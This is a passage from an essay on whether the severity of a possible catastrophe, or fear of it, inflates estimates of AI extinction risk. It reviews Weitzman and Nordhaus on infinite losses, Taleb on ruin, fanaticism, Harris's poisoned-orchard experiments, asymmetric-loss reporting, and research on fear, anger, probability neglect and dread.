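Nordhaus also noticed that the theorem contains no policies. An infinite expected loss is a reason to act only if acting would reduce it. Any asteroids too large to deflect may account for most of the expected loss, but they don't affect how much the world should spend on deflecting smaller ones. Horowitz and Lange (2014), in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*, similarly found that where Weitzman's method applies, a society should spend only a finite amount on protection. Only the first small amount of guaranteed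 future consumption has an infinite price. Once people have secured some, consumption can't fall to zero, and the next unit is worth only a finite amount.

Weitzman had already answered the earlier version of the critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He agreed that the infinity is easy to remove, by limiting utility or cutting off the tail of the distribution, but said that the result then depends on exactly where the limit or cutoff is set. He also observed that Nordhaus used the same utility function in his own models.

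Nordhaus illustrates this dependence with earthquakes. A town planning for the worst earthquake in a hundred years might ban building within 100 metres of a fault. Normally, planning for rarer earthquakes would hardly change the rule. Under the theorem's conditions, the distance would grow to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, as the planners considered ever rarer earthquakes, and they would never reach a final answer.

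Nordhaus and Weitzman also disagreed about whether evidence could justify a cutoff. Nordhaus used ice cores to argue that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air can't warm the planet by more than about 12°C. Weitzman had written that limiting the temperature doesn't limit the harm, because nobody knows what such warming would do to civilisation. He had estimated a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C, though he called this estimate "unbelievably crude". Nordhaus criticised how Weitzman had combined 22 studies to get it. Weitzman replied that a 2% chance would still worry him, and that his argument didn't require believing that disaster was inevitable.

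Nordhaus has the better argument about the infinite loss, which comes from levels of consumption too low for anyone to survive. Weitzman is right that replacing it with a large finite number makes the policy depend on a guess. Neither argument is a reason to think a catastrophe is likely merely because it would be terrible.

### The argument from ruin

Nassim Taleb, known for his writing on rare events, openly defends the infinite-stakes framing. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) define ruin as a loss from which there is no recovery, such as a gambler losing his last coin or a species going extinct. They argue that permanent harm is infinite, so any chance of it outweighs every possible benefit and cost-benefit analysis no longer applies. They would use this reasoning only for dangers that could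 spread across the whole world. They would therefore severely limit genetically modified crops, but assess small-scale nuclear power with ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

Their other argument doesn't need an infinite loss. A 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable once, but a society that accepts it once will probably accept it again. After n exposures, the chance of having survived them all is

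(1 − 1/10,000)^n

After 10,000 exposures the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that policymakers must treat "any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable".

Of the serious defences of precaution, this rule comes closest to what the critics describe, because it requires people to treat a small probability as a certainty. It only covers how to act, so a person could follow it while believing that the chance of ruin is 1 in 10,000. But someone who spends years acting as if ruin were inevitable might lose track of the difference between acting on that assumption and believing it.

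The arithmetic also assumes that the risk stays the same each time. If it starts at 1 in 10,000 and halves with every exposure, the total never exceeds 2 in 10,000. A new technology may be most dangerous at the beginning, before people understand it, or it may become more dangerous as it grows more powerful, as many people expect of AI. Finding out which is true requires knowledge of the technology as well as the mathematics of ruin.

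The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk raises a simpler objection in *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). Crediting the writer Stuart Hayashi, he compares the argument to an experiment without a control group. The risk of modified crops has to be compared with the risk of the alternatives, and Taleb and colleagues assume that doing without them is safer. If ordinary farming also carries some chance of ruin, perhaps through a crop disease that causes worldwide famine, then both choices risk an infinite loss. Taleb and colleagues say that gains are "necessarily finite", but if ruin is infinitely bad because it lasts forever, preventing it must be infinitely good, and a modified crop might do that.

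Taleb and colleagues can reply that life has survived more than 3 billion years of constant small variations, which is why they treat the risk from such variations as practically zero. Breeders' mistakes die out locally, they argue, while a modified crop can spread everywhere before anyone notices a problem. But they also report mass extinctions at intervals of millions of years. If ruin is infinitely bad, they can't treat even a risk of one in several million as zero. They avoid paralysis only by ignoring some small probabilities, which their argument forbids.

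Weitzman considered the same crops and came to the opposite conclusion. He reasoned that countless genetic combinations have already gone through natural selection, so genes chosen to suit farmers are unlikely to outcompete wild ones. He judged the danger much smaller than that of climate change. Both sides appealed to natural selection and took unlimited losses seriously, but they disagreed about how modified plants behave, which biologists can study.

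### Fanaticism and its alternatives

The mugger's problem remains even when the payoffs are finite. Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than any modest good that is certain. A series of reasonable choices can lead to this view, even though it sounds like an obvious mistake.

Suppose one medicine is certain to save 1,000 lives, while a second has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 and otherwise saves nobody. Most people would choose the second, or would if it saved even more people. A third has 99% of the second's chance of working and would save ten times as many people. If every such step is an improvement, then after 1,000 steps the best choice is a medicine that has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of working but would save an unimaginable number of people. After several thousand more steps, the chance is as small as the one Pascal gave the mugger.

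The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have used series like this to show that every theory has one of three unwelcome features. It can be fanatical. It can be timid, which means that at some step it ranks a vastly larger payoff below a smaller one that is slightly more likely. Or it can rank each medicine above the one before but not the last above the first, which makes it hard to choose from the whole set. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism, arguing that rejecting it has even worse consequences.

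People who accept fanaticism can discount the feeling that paying the mugger is absurd. The Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* suggests that this feeling may be poor evidence because human brains can't grasp very large or very small numbers. But a fanatic is easy to exploit. As a commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained, anyone could control his decisions by making unfounded claims with big enough numbers.

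Bounding utility is the neatest form of timidity. If no outcome can be worth more than B happy days to Pascal, an offer with a probability of 10^−16 can't be worth more than 10^−16 × B, and he should keep his wallet unless B exceeds 10^16. A bound also keeps the threshold at the start of this section, c/(rL), above zero, because L then has a maximum. In Jones's model of AI and economic growth, bounding the value of wealth likewise made the probability of extinction matter again.

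The bound has to go somewhere, though, and its position settles a moral question. Suppose the badness of losing N lives is

N / (N + 1 billion)

which can never exceed 1. Losing 8 billion lives scores 0.89, and losing 10^16 scores almost exactly 1. Someone with this scale would accept an 88% chance of losing 10^16 lives to avoid the certain loss of 8 billion, although the gamble costs about a million times as many lives on average. A higher bound would make this person care more about future generations, but would also make them easier to mug.

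A bound on the total value of history also has the odd result that the good done by saving a life today would depend on how many people have already lived, and how well. A charity might need to know about conditions in ancient Egypt before deciding whether to buy malaria nets.

Another way to be timid is to ignore any probability below some cut-off. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post, argues that very small probabilities may violate an unstated assumption of expected utility theory, which would give a principled reason to ignore them. The post concedes that the choice of cut-off remains a bit arbitrary. The result also depends on how people divide up a risk, as it did in Lewis's example of crossing the road.

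Weitzman criticized climate economists for setting a probability to exactly zero just because it is small and imprecise, since an imprecise estimate may be far too low. The same criticism applies here, because someone who puts a danger at 1 in 10 million but admits the estimate could be off by a factor of 100 can't be sure the danger is below a cut-off of 1 in a million.

Published estimates of AI risk are well above that cut-off. But the cut-off could still rule out much of the work on reducing the risk, because, as Thornley argued with his coin, the relevant probability is the chance that the work makes a difference. If millions of people could each reduce the danger very slightly, and all ignored chances that small, nobody would act, and they would all face a danger that each would have paid to reduce.

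## Does a worse outcome seem more likely?

The critics' charge depends on a severity effect, in which people judge an event more likely because it would be worse. Everyday evidence can't settle whether the effect exists, because the worst events are usually also the rarest. For example, in data that the psychologist Thomas Wallsten reanalysed in 1981, radiographers overestimated the chance that a growth was malignant. Severity could explain this, but so could rarity, since malignant growths are less common than harmless ones and people tend to overestimate the chance of anything rare. In his doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, Harris (2009) concludes that a proper test has to change how bad an event is while keeping its probability the same.

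### The poisoned orchard

*Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) reports the main results of such a test, and the thesis gives the details. Online volunteers saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree. Grey trees bore good apples and yellow trees bore bad ones. A farmer's young daughter might pick an apple from any tree at random, and the volunteers estimated the chance that she would pick from a yellow tree. Half read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and the other half that they were sour.

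Both groups saw the same three grids, in which yellow trees made up less than 5%, half, or more than 90% of the orchard. Counting the cells would have taken far too long, so people had to estimate, but they had all the evidence in front of them.

Those who read about poison gave higher estimates, by about 5 percentage points on average, judging by the reported statistics. In an exact repeat with 100 new people, the difference was just under 3 points. It was about 3 points in a third experiment, which used new colours, new proportions and more closely matched stories. The last two results were only just statistically significant.

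People also overestimated a small probability when almost nothing was at stake, a more ordinary error but a larger one. When fewer than 5% of the trees were yellow, even people who thought the apples were merely sour put the chance at 13% on average, which was at least 8 points too high.

### Whether anyone can still act

Harris also ran two experiments that found no severity effect. A bomber is running out of fuel and has to drop its bomb, which will either land safely in a river or explode on the ground beside it. Some participants were told the ground was empty farmland, and others that it was a crowded city where the explosion would kill everyone. The two groups' estimates differed by only about a point, even though the death of one child had raised estimates. With only 171 usable participants between them, the two experiments could easily have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points.

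Harris suspected that the stories differed in whether anyone could still prevent the harm. The bomb was going to fall whatever people thought, but the farmer could keep his daughter out of the orchard. To check, he tested two versions of the poisoned apples story. Some participants read that the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which might hurt the girl, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. Others read that he had tried everything and could do nothing more. The first group's estimates were about 3 points higher on average, although the poison was equally deadly in both versions.

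Harris's last experiment varied both severity and control. In its scenario, debris from Royal Air Force training flights might fall on either a town or wasteland. The Air Force either wanted the estimate while it was still considering the site or had no other site to use. Estimates were higher for the town when the Air Force still had a choice, but not clearly different when it had none. The direct test of whether control changed the effect of severity was not statistically significant. Harris relied instead on comparisons he had planned in advance, which fit his prediction. The evidence that control matters is therefore good but not conclusive.

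### Why a cautious person reports a higher number

Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, had already proposed an explanation that fits this pattern. Someone who underestimates their risk of skin cancer may skip check-ups and die, while someone who overestimates it wastes a few hours at the doctor's. When a person is unsure of a probability and one kind of mistake is much more harmful, it makes sense to lean towards the other. Psychologists call this the asymmetric-loss account. It predicts no effect when nobody can act on the estimate, since neither mistake then does any harm.

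Suppose you must report a single number r for an unknown probability p, and each point of underestimation costs k times as much as each point of overestimation. Raising r a little costs one unit if p is below r, and saves k units if p is above it. You should keep raising it until the two balance:

P(p < r) = k × P(p > r)

This happens when you think the probability that the true figure is below r is k/(k+1). If k is 1, you report your median, the figure you think is as likely to be too high as too low. If k is 9, you report your 90th percentile, the figure you think has a one in ten chance of being too low.

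How far that is from the median depends on how unsure you are. Imagine that your median is 1% and that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ln 5. You then think there is about a two in three chance that the true figure lies within a factor of five of 1%, between 0.2% and 5%. The 90th percentile of a bell curve is 1.28 standard deviations above its middle, so the best report is

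1% × 5^1.28 ≈ 8%

You would report 8% without having changed any of your beliefs. The table shows how the reported probability changes with the penalty for underestimating and the width of the uncertainty, with the median fixed at 1%.

| Cost of underestimating, compared with overestimating | Uncertain by a factor of two | Uncertain by a factor of five |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1% | 1% |
| 3 times | 1.6% | 3% |
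| 9 times | 2.4% | 8% |
| 99 times | 5% | 42% |

Someone who knew the chance was exactly 1% would report 1% in every row. The exaggeration is greatest when the stakes are high and the evidence is poor, and both are true of extinction. If underestimating were infinitely bad, the best report would be the highest figure you couldn't rule out.

This gives the critics a better mechanism than any they have offered, because it explains how enormous stakes can lead to a high p(doom) without assuming that people are neurotic or in a cult. However, people have this incentive to exaggerate only if they expect others to act on the number they report, and to do too little if it is low. Someone who thinks extinction is infinitely bad but is deciding alone gains nothing by exaggerating.

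### Sensible caution, until someone multiplies

An engineer recommending a levee height will choose one that the river probably won't reach. The height is a recommendation that should include a margin of safety, so it isn't a biased forecast of the river. The farmer who asks about his orchard may want the same kind of answer.

Multiplying the cautious number by the stakes, as if it were a probability, counts the stakes twice. Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage and the government could prevent it for $5 billion. The right probability to use is the average of the values you think p might have, weighted by how likely you think each one is. In the example above that is about 3.5%, which is higher than the median because the large values pull it up. The expected damage is then $3.5 billion, so prevention isn't worth $5 billion. With the reported 8%, the expected damage becomes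 $8 billion and prevention seems worthwhile, but the stakes have been counted once in raising the probability to 8% and again in the $100 billion.

The margins can also accumulate as a number passes from person to person. Suppose an official mistook the 8% for a best guess. If the official was just as unsure and added the same margin, the next reader would see 62%.

Professional weather forecasters seem to do something similar. Some weather services ask them to rate a storm's likelihood and impact separately, then place the warning on a grid that combines the two. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024) reports that a storm's severity influenced how forecasters in Southeast Asia rated its likelihood. Severity also affected the numbers they gave when they translated other people's warnings back into probabilities. The forecasters seemed unaware of this influence,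 though the researchers say they hadn't designed the study to test awareness well. The results fit the asymmetric-loss account, but the researchers think the cause still needs testing.

If people raise only the probability they report, and not the one they believe, the critics are wrong to call it misjudgment. Harris thinks the belief probably changes too, but admits that this is hard to settle. His best evidence is a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese (1999), in which people haggled over a used truck and wrote down their guesses of the other side's limit. Buyers and sellers both guessed in their own favour, even though their opponents never saw the guesses. Some still believed their guesses after the other side revealed its true limit, and decided that their opponents were lying. This looks like sincere belief, but it could equally be ordinary wishful thinking.

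In Coleman and colleagues' training experiment, practice at multiplying probability by harm lowered people's estimates of how likely extinction is. People may have been raising their estimates because extinction would be so bad, and stopped once they could count the harm separately. But the low odds in the training example may also explain the drop.

### Hearing "a slight chance"

People often learn about risks in words rather than numbers, which leaves more room for an outcome's severity to affect how likely it seems. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, Weber and Hilton (1990) studied how people interpret such words. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* describes one of their experiments, in which participants heard a doctor use the same phrase about conditions such as warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer, and said what probability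 they thought the doctor meant.

People take the same words to mean a higher probability when an event is more common, so "likely" suggests a higher chance of rain in London than in Cairo. Most people therefore gave a higher number for a "slight chance" of stomach trouble than for a "slight chance" of skin cancer. But those who thought they were equally prone to both gave the higher number for cancer. After allowing for how common each condition was, Weber and Hilton found that people took the same words to mean a higher probability when the outcome was worse.

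Harris re-examined these results and found them less consistent than they sound. The effect was reliable in only four of the medical stories. One of the four involved deciding whether to have a flu jab that carried a chance of life-threatening side effects, while the less serious stories it was compared with gave the patient little or nothing to decide. The effect was not reliable in stories where a doctor merely predicted an ulcer or influenza. This pattern fits his view that severity matters when people can act, but he noticed it only after the results were in.

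Another explanation is tact. If a friend tells you that your breath is "possibly" why people avoid you, you can be fairly sure that it is. Doctors also soften bad news, and patients might reasonably expect more softening when the news is worse. A patient who hears "possibly" and thinks of a high number may be correcting for the doctor's tact, in which case the patient's view of the odds needn't be distorted.

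### Do people expect what they want?

If people believed what they wished to believe, terrible outcomes would seem less likely. People do often predict the outcome they want. In 1932, 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected him to win the US presidential election, while 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. But these figures don't show that wishes caused the predictions, because voters may also come to prefer the candidate they expect to win, or may hear mostly good news about their own side. Similarly, if people in a survey who dread AI also think catastrophe likely, that doesn't show that dread caused the belief.

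*The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (Krizan and Windschitl, 2007) reviewed only experiments in which researchers varied how much people wanted an outcome they couldn't control. The classic experiment uses a pack of cards. In the earliest version, from 1951, children knew that one card in ten had a picture on it. Nearly half expected to draw a picture if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one.

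The answer turned out to depend on what researchers asked for.

| What people gave | Samples | People | Average effect of wanting the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no prediction in a game of chance | 12 | 841 | Odds of predicting it 2.26 times as high |
| A probability or a rating of confidence in a game of chance | 9 | 286 | 0.01 standard deviations |
| A probability in a contest or other realistic event | 5 | 409 | 0.20 standard deviations |

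The effect on yes-or-no predictions is roughly the difference between 40% and 60% of people saying yes. But it disappeared when people gave probabilities for the same kind of game. Windschitl and colleagues (2010), in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions*, explain this as biased guessing. When people know the odds are even but have to make a prediction, they name the result they would like, while staying realistic about the odds.

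In more lifelike cases, wanting an outcome did raise its estimated probability slightly. In one pair of experiments, people watched two teams throw darts and rated their own team's chances between 3 and 10 points higher than the other team did. But in a quiz experiment, people were too optimistic about their teammates on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones, which isn't simple wishful thinking. The average of 0.20 is probably a little high, because it leaves out two experiments that found no significant effect and didn't report enough figures to be included.

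Biased guessing may not fully explain optimistic predictions. When Simmons and Massey (2012) offered sports fans large rewards for accurate predictions, the fans still picked their favourite teams much more often than neutral people did. Optimism was also strong among fans whose later answers suggested they believed their predictions. However, the fans were not assigned their teams at random, and a lifelong supporter may have reasons for confidence other than wanting the team to win.

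Harris also used his coloured grids to test for wishful thinking. In one of four experiments, the prize in a lucky dip was either a diamond-encrusted Rolex worth £9,820 or a Rolex paperweight worth £9.99. None of the four found that a better outcome seemed more likely. He regards this as consistent with the asymmetric-loss account, because he counts only a harm as a loss, and a possible good outcome brings either a benefit or nothing. Weber, by contrast, had argued that underestimating the likelihood of a good outcome can also lead to a loss, because confidence sometimes helps to bring the outcome about.

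### Excitement as a possible cause

A rival theory, proposed by Vosgerau (2010) in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, would have helped the critics' case. It holds that having a stake in an event makes people physically aroused, and that they mistake the arousal for a sign that the event is likely. Larger stakes would then raise probability estimates for good and bad outcomes alike, whether or not anyone could act. Vosgerau reported four studies in support, the last with football fans, and concluded that pessimism might be as common as optimism.

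If this theory is right, someone who considers extinction infinitely bad would overestimate its probability, and someone who considers AI's benefits immeasurably valuable would overestimate the probability of those benefits. Verdon's hopes would then be as suspect as the fears of the people he criticises.

The theory has not held up. De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce Vosgerau's results, and their pooled evidence favoured no effect. De Molière had described four failed attempts in her thesis, *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates* (2015). She also measured participants' sweating, a standard sign of arousal, and found no evidence that arousal was responsible.

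Her other experiments supported the asymmetric-loss account. Across four studies, people who felt powerful gave higher probabilities to bad events, and people who felt powerless did not. Results from varying whether anyone could control the event suggested that the powerful were responding to the consequences of underestimating it. Harris, her co-author on the replications, had his own theory to defend, so tests by researchers with no stake in either account would be useful.

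### From orchards to extinction

Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on extinction. Researchers would give two groups the same evidence about how likely a system is to fail, tell one that a failure would kill everyone and the other that it would cause a week of power cuts, and compare their estimates. The orchard results come from a fictional story about one child. The odds were shown on the screen and were never much below 5%, and many people put the risk of extinction far lower than that.

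There are two reasons to expect a larger effect with extinction. The participants in the orchard could see the trees, so they had little uncertainty to be cautious about, whereas serious estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of more than 100. Krizan and Windschitl also suggest that people keep their predictions realistic partly because events will show whether they were right, and there is almost no such check on forecasts of extinction.

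Other evidence points towards a smaller effect, or none. The effect of severity largely disappeared when people had no control over the outcome, and most people have little influence over whether humanity survives. People facing electric shocks they couldn't prevent even leaned towards believing they were safe. A government adviser has more influence, and might give a minister a higher probability than they would give a curious friend.

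The asymmetric-loss formula also shows how strong caution would have to be to explain the present dispute. Suppose that the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, who gave 20%, really shared the sceptics' median of 0.12%, with an uncertainty of a factor of five, and that caution accounted for the difference. They would have to treat an underestimate as more than 1,300 times as bad as an overestimate. Someone who thinks extinction outweighs everything else might do that, but no experiment has found a severity effect anywhere near large enough to turn 0.12% into 20%.

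Researchers could look for such caution by asking people with a high p(doom) for their median estimate and plausible range, as well as the number they give in public. If someone's public figure is 20% and their median is 2%, a government should find out how much of the difference is a margin of safety before multiplying the 20% by the harm of everyone dying.

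## What does fear do to judgments of risk?

Caution alone can push an estimate up, as the poisoned orchard suggested, but Verdon's complaint is about fear. Fear could make people think a danger is more likely, make them care less about how likely it is, or change what they do about it. A nervous passenger who knows that fatal crashes happen on fewer than one flight in a million may still refuse to board. He has the odds right, as Ana did with her house, so Verdon's complaint wouldn't apply to him.

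### Fear, anger and the odds

Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they seem to have opposite effects on estimates of risk. In *Fear, anger, and risk*, Lerner and Keltner (2001) found that fearful people were pessimistic about the future, while angry people were about as optimistic as happy ones. They argued that fear makes events seem uncertain and uncontrollable, that anger makes them seem certain and controllable, and that people carry these impressions over to other judgments. The pattern appeared both in people who were fearful or angry by temperament and in people in whom the researchers induced the emotion. The second result is better evidence that the emotion was the cause.

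Most of the evidence came from students, who compared their own chances of events such as an early heart attack with those of people like them. Someone who answers "more likely than average" might be right, so researchers can use these ratings to compare how pessimistic students are, but not to tell whether any of them are mistaken.

In *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025) repeated the three studies of temperament with 780 Americans. They confirmed the pattern for optimism in general, for good events and for ambiguous events, but not for willingness to gamble or for bad events, which are the ones relevant to existential risk. In the public record of the study's peer review, *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework*, Chambers (2024) describes the evidence as mixed.

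The link with fear was fairly strong, with a correlation of −0.39 between fearfulness and optimism. Anger was less straightforward. Lu and colleagues found that angrier people were slightly less optimistic (−0.15), the opposite of the original claim. But angry people also tend to be fearful (a correlation of 0.54), and the standard formula for separating two overlapping traits gives anger an effect of

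(−0.15 + 0.39 × 0.54) / (1 − 0.54²) ≈ 0.09

Among equally fearful people, the angrier ones were slightly more optimistic. The retest left out the experiment that induced the emotions, so it doesn't show that fear caused the pessimism.

The best evidence that fear changes judgments of risk comes from *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, in which Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues studied a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans in the autumn of 2001, after the September 11 attacks. They used clips of real media coverage that had either frightened or angered people in pilot tests, according to their account, which Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Security Perception*. The frightening clips raised estimates of risk and plans for precautions, and the angering clips lowered both. Men gave lower estimates than women, and differences in emotion accounted for 60 to 80%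 of that gap.

In *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks*, Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues (2005) surveyed a national sample again a year later. Fear again raised people's predictions of risk, and anger lowered them. Both emotions also shifted people's judgments of how great the risk had been over the previous year.

Almost everyone overestimated the danger of terrorism. According to The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003), people put their own chance of being directly affected by a terrorist attack in the next year at 20%, and the average American's at 48%. Even the lower figure implies about 57 million victims. Some of the overestimate may arise because many people say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea, and a few such answers raise an average a lot. Panic doesn't fully explain the estimates either, since *Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade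 Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) found that judgments of terrorism risk varied with whether people lived within 100 miles of the site, while judgments of routine risks did not.

Anger therefore brought people closer to the truth in 2001, but only because people usually overestimated the risk. With a danger that most people underrate, anger would make their estimates worse. Anyone who distrusts frightened people's estimates of AI risk should also distrust the estimates of people who are furious with regulators.

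These results seem to conflict with the electric shock experiments, where people under threat leaned towards believing they were safe. Engelmann and colleagues' participants could do nothing about the shock, whereas people worried about terrorism could change their travel plans. The news clips may also have reminded people of dangers they had forgotten. Nobody has yet shown which difference explains the conflicting results.

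### Are people who fear AI simply anxious?

Verdon says that neurotic people spend all day imagining frightening futures. Psychologists use "neuroticism" to mean a tendency to feel anxious and upset easily, so researchers can use surveys to check whether people high in it are more worried about AI.

Guingrich and Graziano, in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, found some support in a survey of 402 US adults, where those who were less neurotic and less lonely took a more favourable view of AI's large-scale effects. But the survey dates from June 2023 and, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, it asked whether people agreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most disagreed. An anxious person will agree more with a sentence that begins "I worry", even if they think a takeover is no more likely than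 anyone else does.

The evidence about the people Verdon has in mind conflicts. AE Studio, a company that works on AI alignment, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. Both groups scored higher on neuroticism than the general population, and AE Studio suggested that sensitivity to negative emotion may help draw people to the work. But AE Studio recruited its volunteers through posts on two forums, and the comparison group seems to have been Brazilian. When some 1,500 effective altruists took a short personality test in 2018, the men were less neurotic than other men of their age. Neither survey compared each person's anxiety with their p(doom). If people with a higher p(doom) were more anxious, the belief could be causing the anxiety, since anyone who expects to die in a catastrophe has a reason to be upset.

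In *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 US adults in October 2025 about 16 worries, from deepfakes to superintelligence. Women and more spiritual people were slightly more concerned, but all the personal characteristics together explained only 8% of the variation in concern. The survey didn't measure anxiety, so it can't show whether emotion explains the difference between men and women, as it largely did after September 11.

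Knowledge may matter more than temperament among experts. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Perhaps learning the arguments persuades people, or perhaps only worried people learn them, in which case their familiarity is little evidence of who is right. Verdon could still be right that anxiety produces high estimates, but he would need to show that making people more or less anxious changes their p(doom).

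### Seven dollars to avoid a 1% chance

Fear can also distort a decision when the probability is printed on the page. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid it. Others considered the same chance of losing $20. The median prices were:

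| | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance of losing money rose 99-fold, the amount people would pay to avoid the loss rose 18-fold. When the chance of a shock rose just as much, the amount rose by less than half, from $7 to $10. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, so people offered roughly 70 times too much. They didn't have to estimate the chance of a shock, so a false belief about it can't explain the $7.

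In the usual psychological theories of choice, people may give small probabilities too much weight, but the weight is the same whatever the outcome. Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that the weight depends on how much emotion the outcome arouses. When feelings are strong, people react sharply to the difference between no chance and some chance, but hardly notice whether the chance is small or large.

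In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) reviewed experiments with similar results, in which people waited for a possible shock while researchers measured signs of arousal such as heart rate. Arousal depended on how strong people expected the shock to be but hardly at all on its probability, unless the probability was zero. Loewenstein and colleagues concluded that people's feelings about a risk can differ from their own assessment of it, and that when they do, people often act on the feelings.

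In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) built on the shock prices and asked law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. With a plain description, the median offer rose from $25 for a risk of one in a million to $100 for a risk of one in 100,000. When he described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the median was $100 for both risks. The average still rose from about $133 to $241, so the students hadn't ignored the odds completely. Sunstein worried that frightened voters would demand expensive protection against remote dangers, and he thought governments should respond with information rather than simply giving in. He also recognised that fear is a real harm, so it can be worth reducing even when the danger is tiny.

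Rottenstreich and Hsee's best-known result did not replicate. Given a choice between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star, 70% of participants chose the money. Given a 1% chance of either, 65% preferred the chance of a kiss. The study had only 40 participants. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated the study with more than 7,000 people in *Many Labs 2*, a project that retested 28 psychological findings around the world. They did not find the reversal, and the small difference they did find was in the opposite direction.

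The failure in *Many Labs 2* doesn't refute the shock prices, because the study didn't retest them and a kiss is a pleasure rather than a threat, but it does remove the neatest evidence for the theory behind them. In *Valuing Money and Things*, McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) offer an explanation that doesn't involve emotion. Anyone can work out that 1% of $20 is 20 cents, but there is no obvious way to take 1% of a shock, so people may give a vague price for any outcome that doesn't come in dollars, frightening or not. Sunstein's two descriptions of cancer avoid this problem because neither outcome was money, but his sample was small.

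Extinction is both frightening and hard to price, so either explanation suggests that people will respond too little to its probability. Like an infinite loss, this insensitivity gives them no reason to exaggerate the probability. Probability neglect can explain why a person demands drastic action at low odds, but not why the concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's project gave higher odds than the sceptics.

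### Learning about danger from experience

People in these experiments read the probabilities. When people have to discover a rare danger for themselves, they tend to act as if it were less likely than it is. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) offered a choice between losing 3 for certain and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% gambled. Others sampled the outcomes of each option by pressing two buttons as many times as they liked before making a choice that counted, and 72% of them gambled.

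Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. People typically tried each button only about seven times, and the chance of not seeing a 10% event in seven tries is

0.9⁷ ≈ 48%

Nearly half would never have experienced the large loss, so their choice was reasonable given what they had seen. For a danger that occurs once in 1,000 tries, more than 99% would not have experienced it.

This may help explain why people underinsure against floods, and it could also apply to AI. A programmer who has used AI every day for years has had thousands of sessions without a catastrophe. Those sessions are good evidence about the tool they use, but weak evidence about a more capable system that doesn't exist yet. Someone who knows AI mostly from books and podcasts is relying on descriptions, and people give rare events too much weight when they have only descriptions of them. The two could disagree about the danger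 even if they were equally anxious and intelligent.

### Dread as a judgment of value

The psychologist Paul Slovic asked people to rate hazards such as nuclear power, pesticides and bicycles on how new, controllable or deadly they were. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, and he reduced them to two main factors in *Perception of Risk* (1987). "Dread" combined lack of control, potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. "Unknown" covered hazards that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed expected deaths more closely.

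Nuclear power was the extreme case. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. Yet when Slovic and his colleagues asked how many people each would kill in a typical year, the same two lay groups gave nuclear power the lowest figure. They expected it to kill almost no one in most years but feared it would kill an enormous number in a disastrous one.

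Slovic concluded that ordinary people often know roughly how many people a hazard kills but mean more than that by "risk". They may object to a danger because nobody asked for their consent, because other people get the benefits or because it threatens future generations. These objections are not mistakes about probability. A person can reasonably think it is worse for 1,000 people to die in a factory explosion than for 1,000 mountaineers to die climbing, because the factory's neighbours never agreed to the risk.

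An AI catastrophe would score high on nearly every item in both factors. Slovic's work therefore predicts that people will call AI very risky, but not that their p(doom) will be too high. It also suggests that survey researchers who ask "how great is the risk?" and treat the answer as a probability can mistake a complaint about consent or fairness for a forecast.

His argument has a limit, though, because dread can reflect good values and still lead to bad decisions. People who act on it can run into other dangers that they dread less.

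### Driving instead of flying

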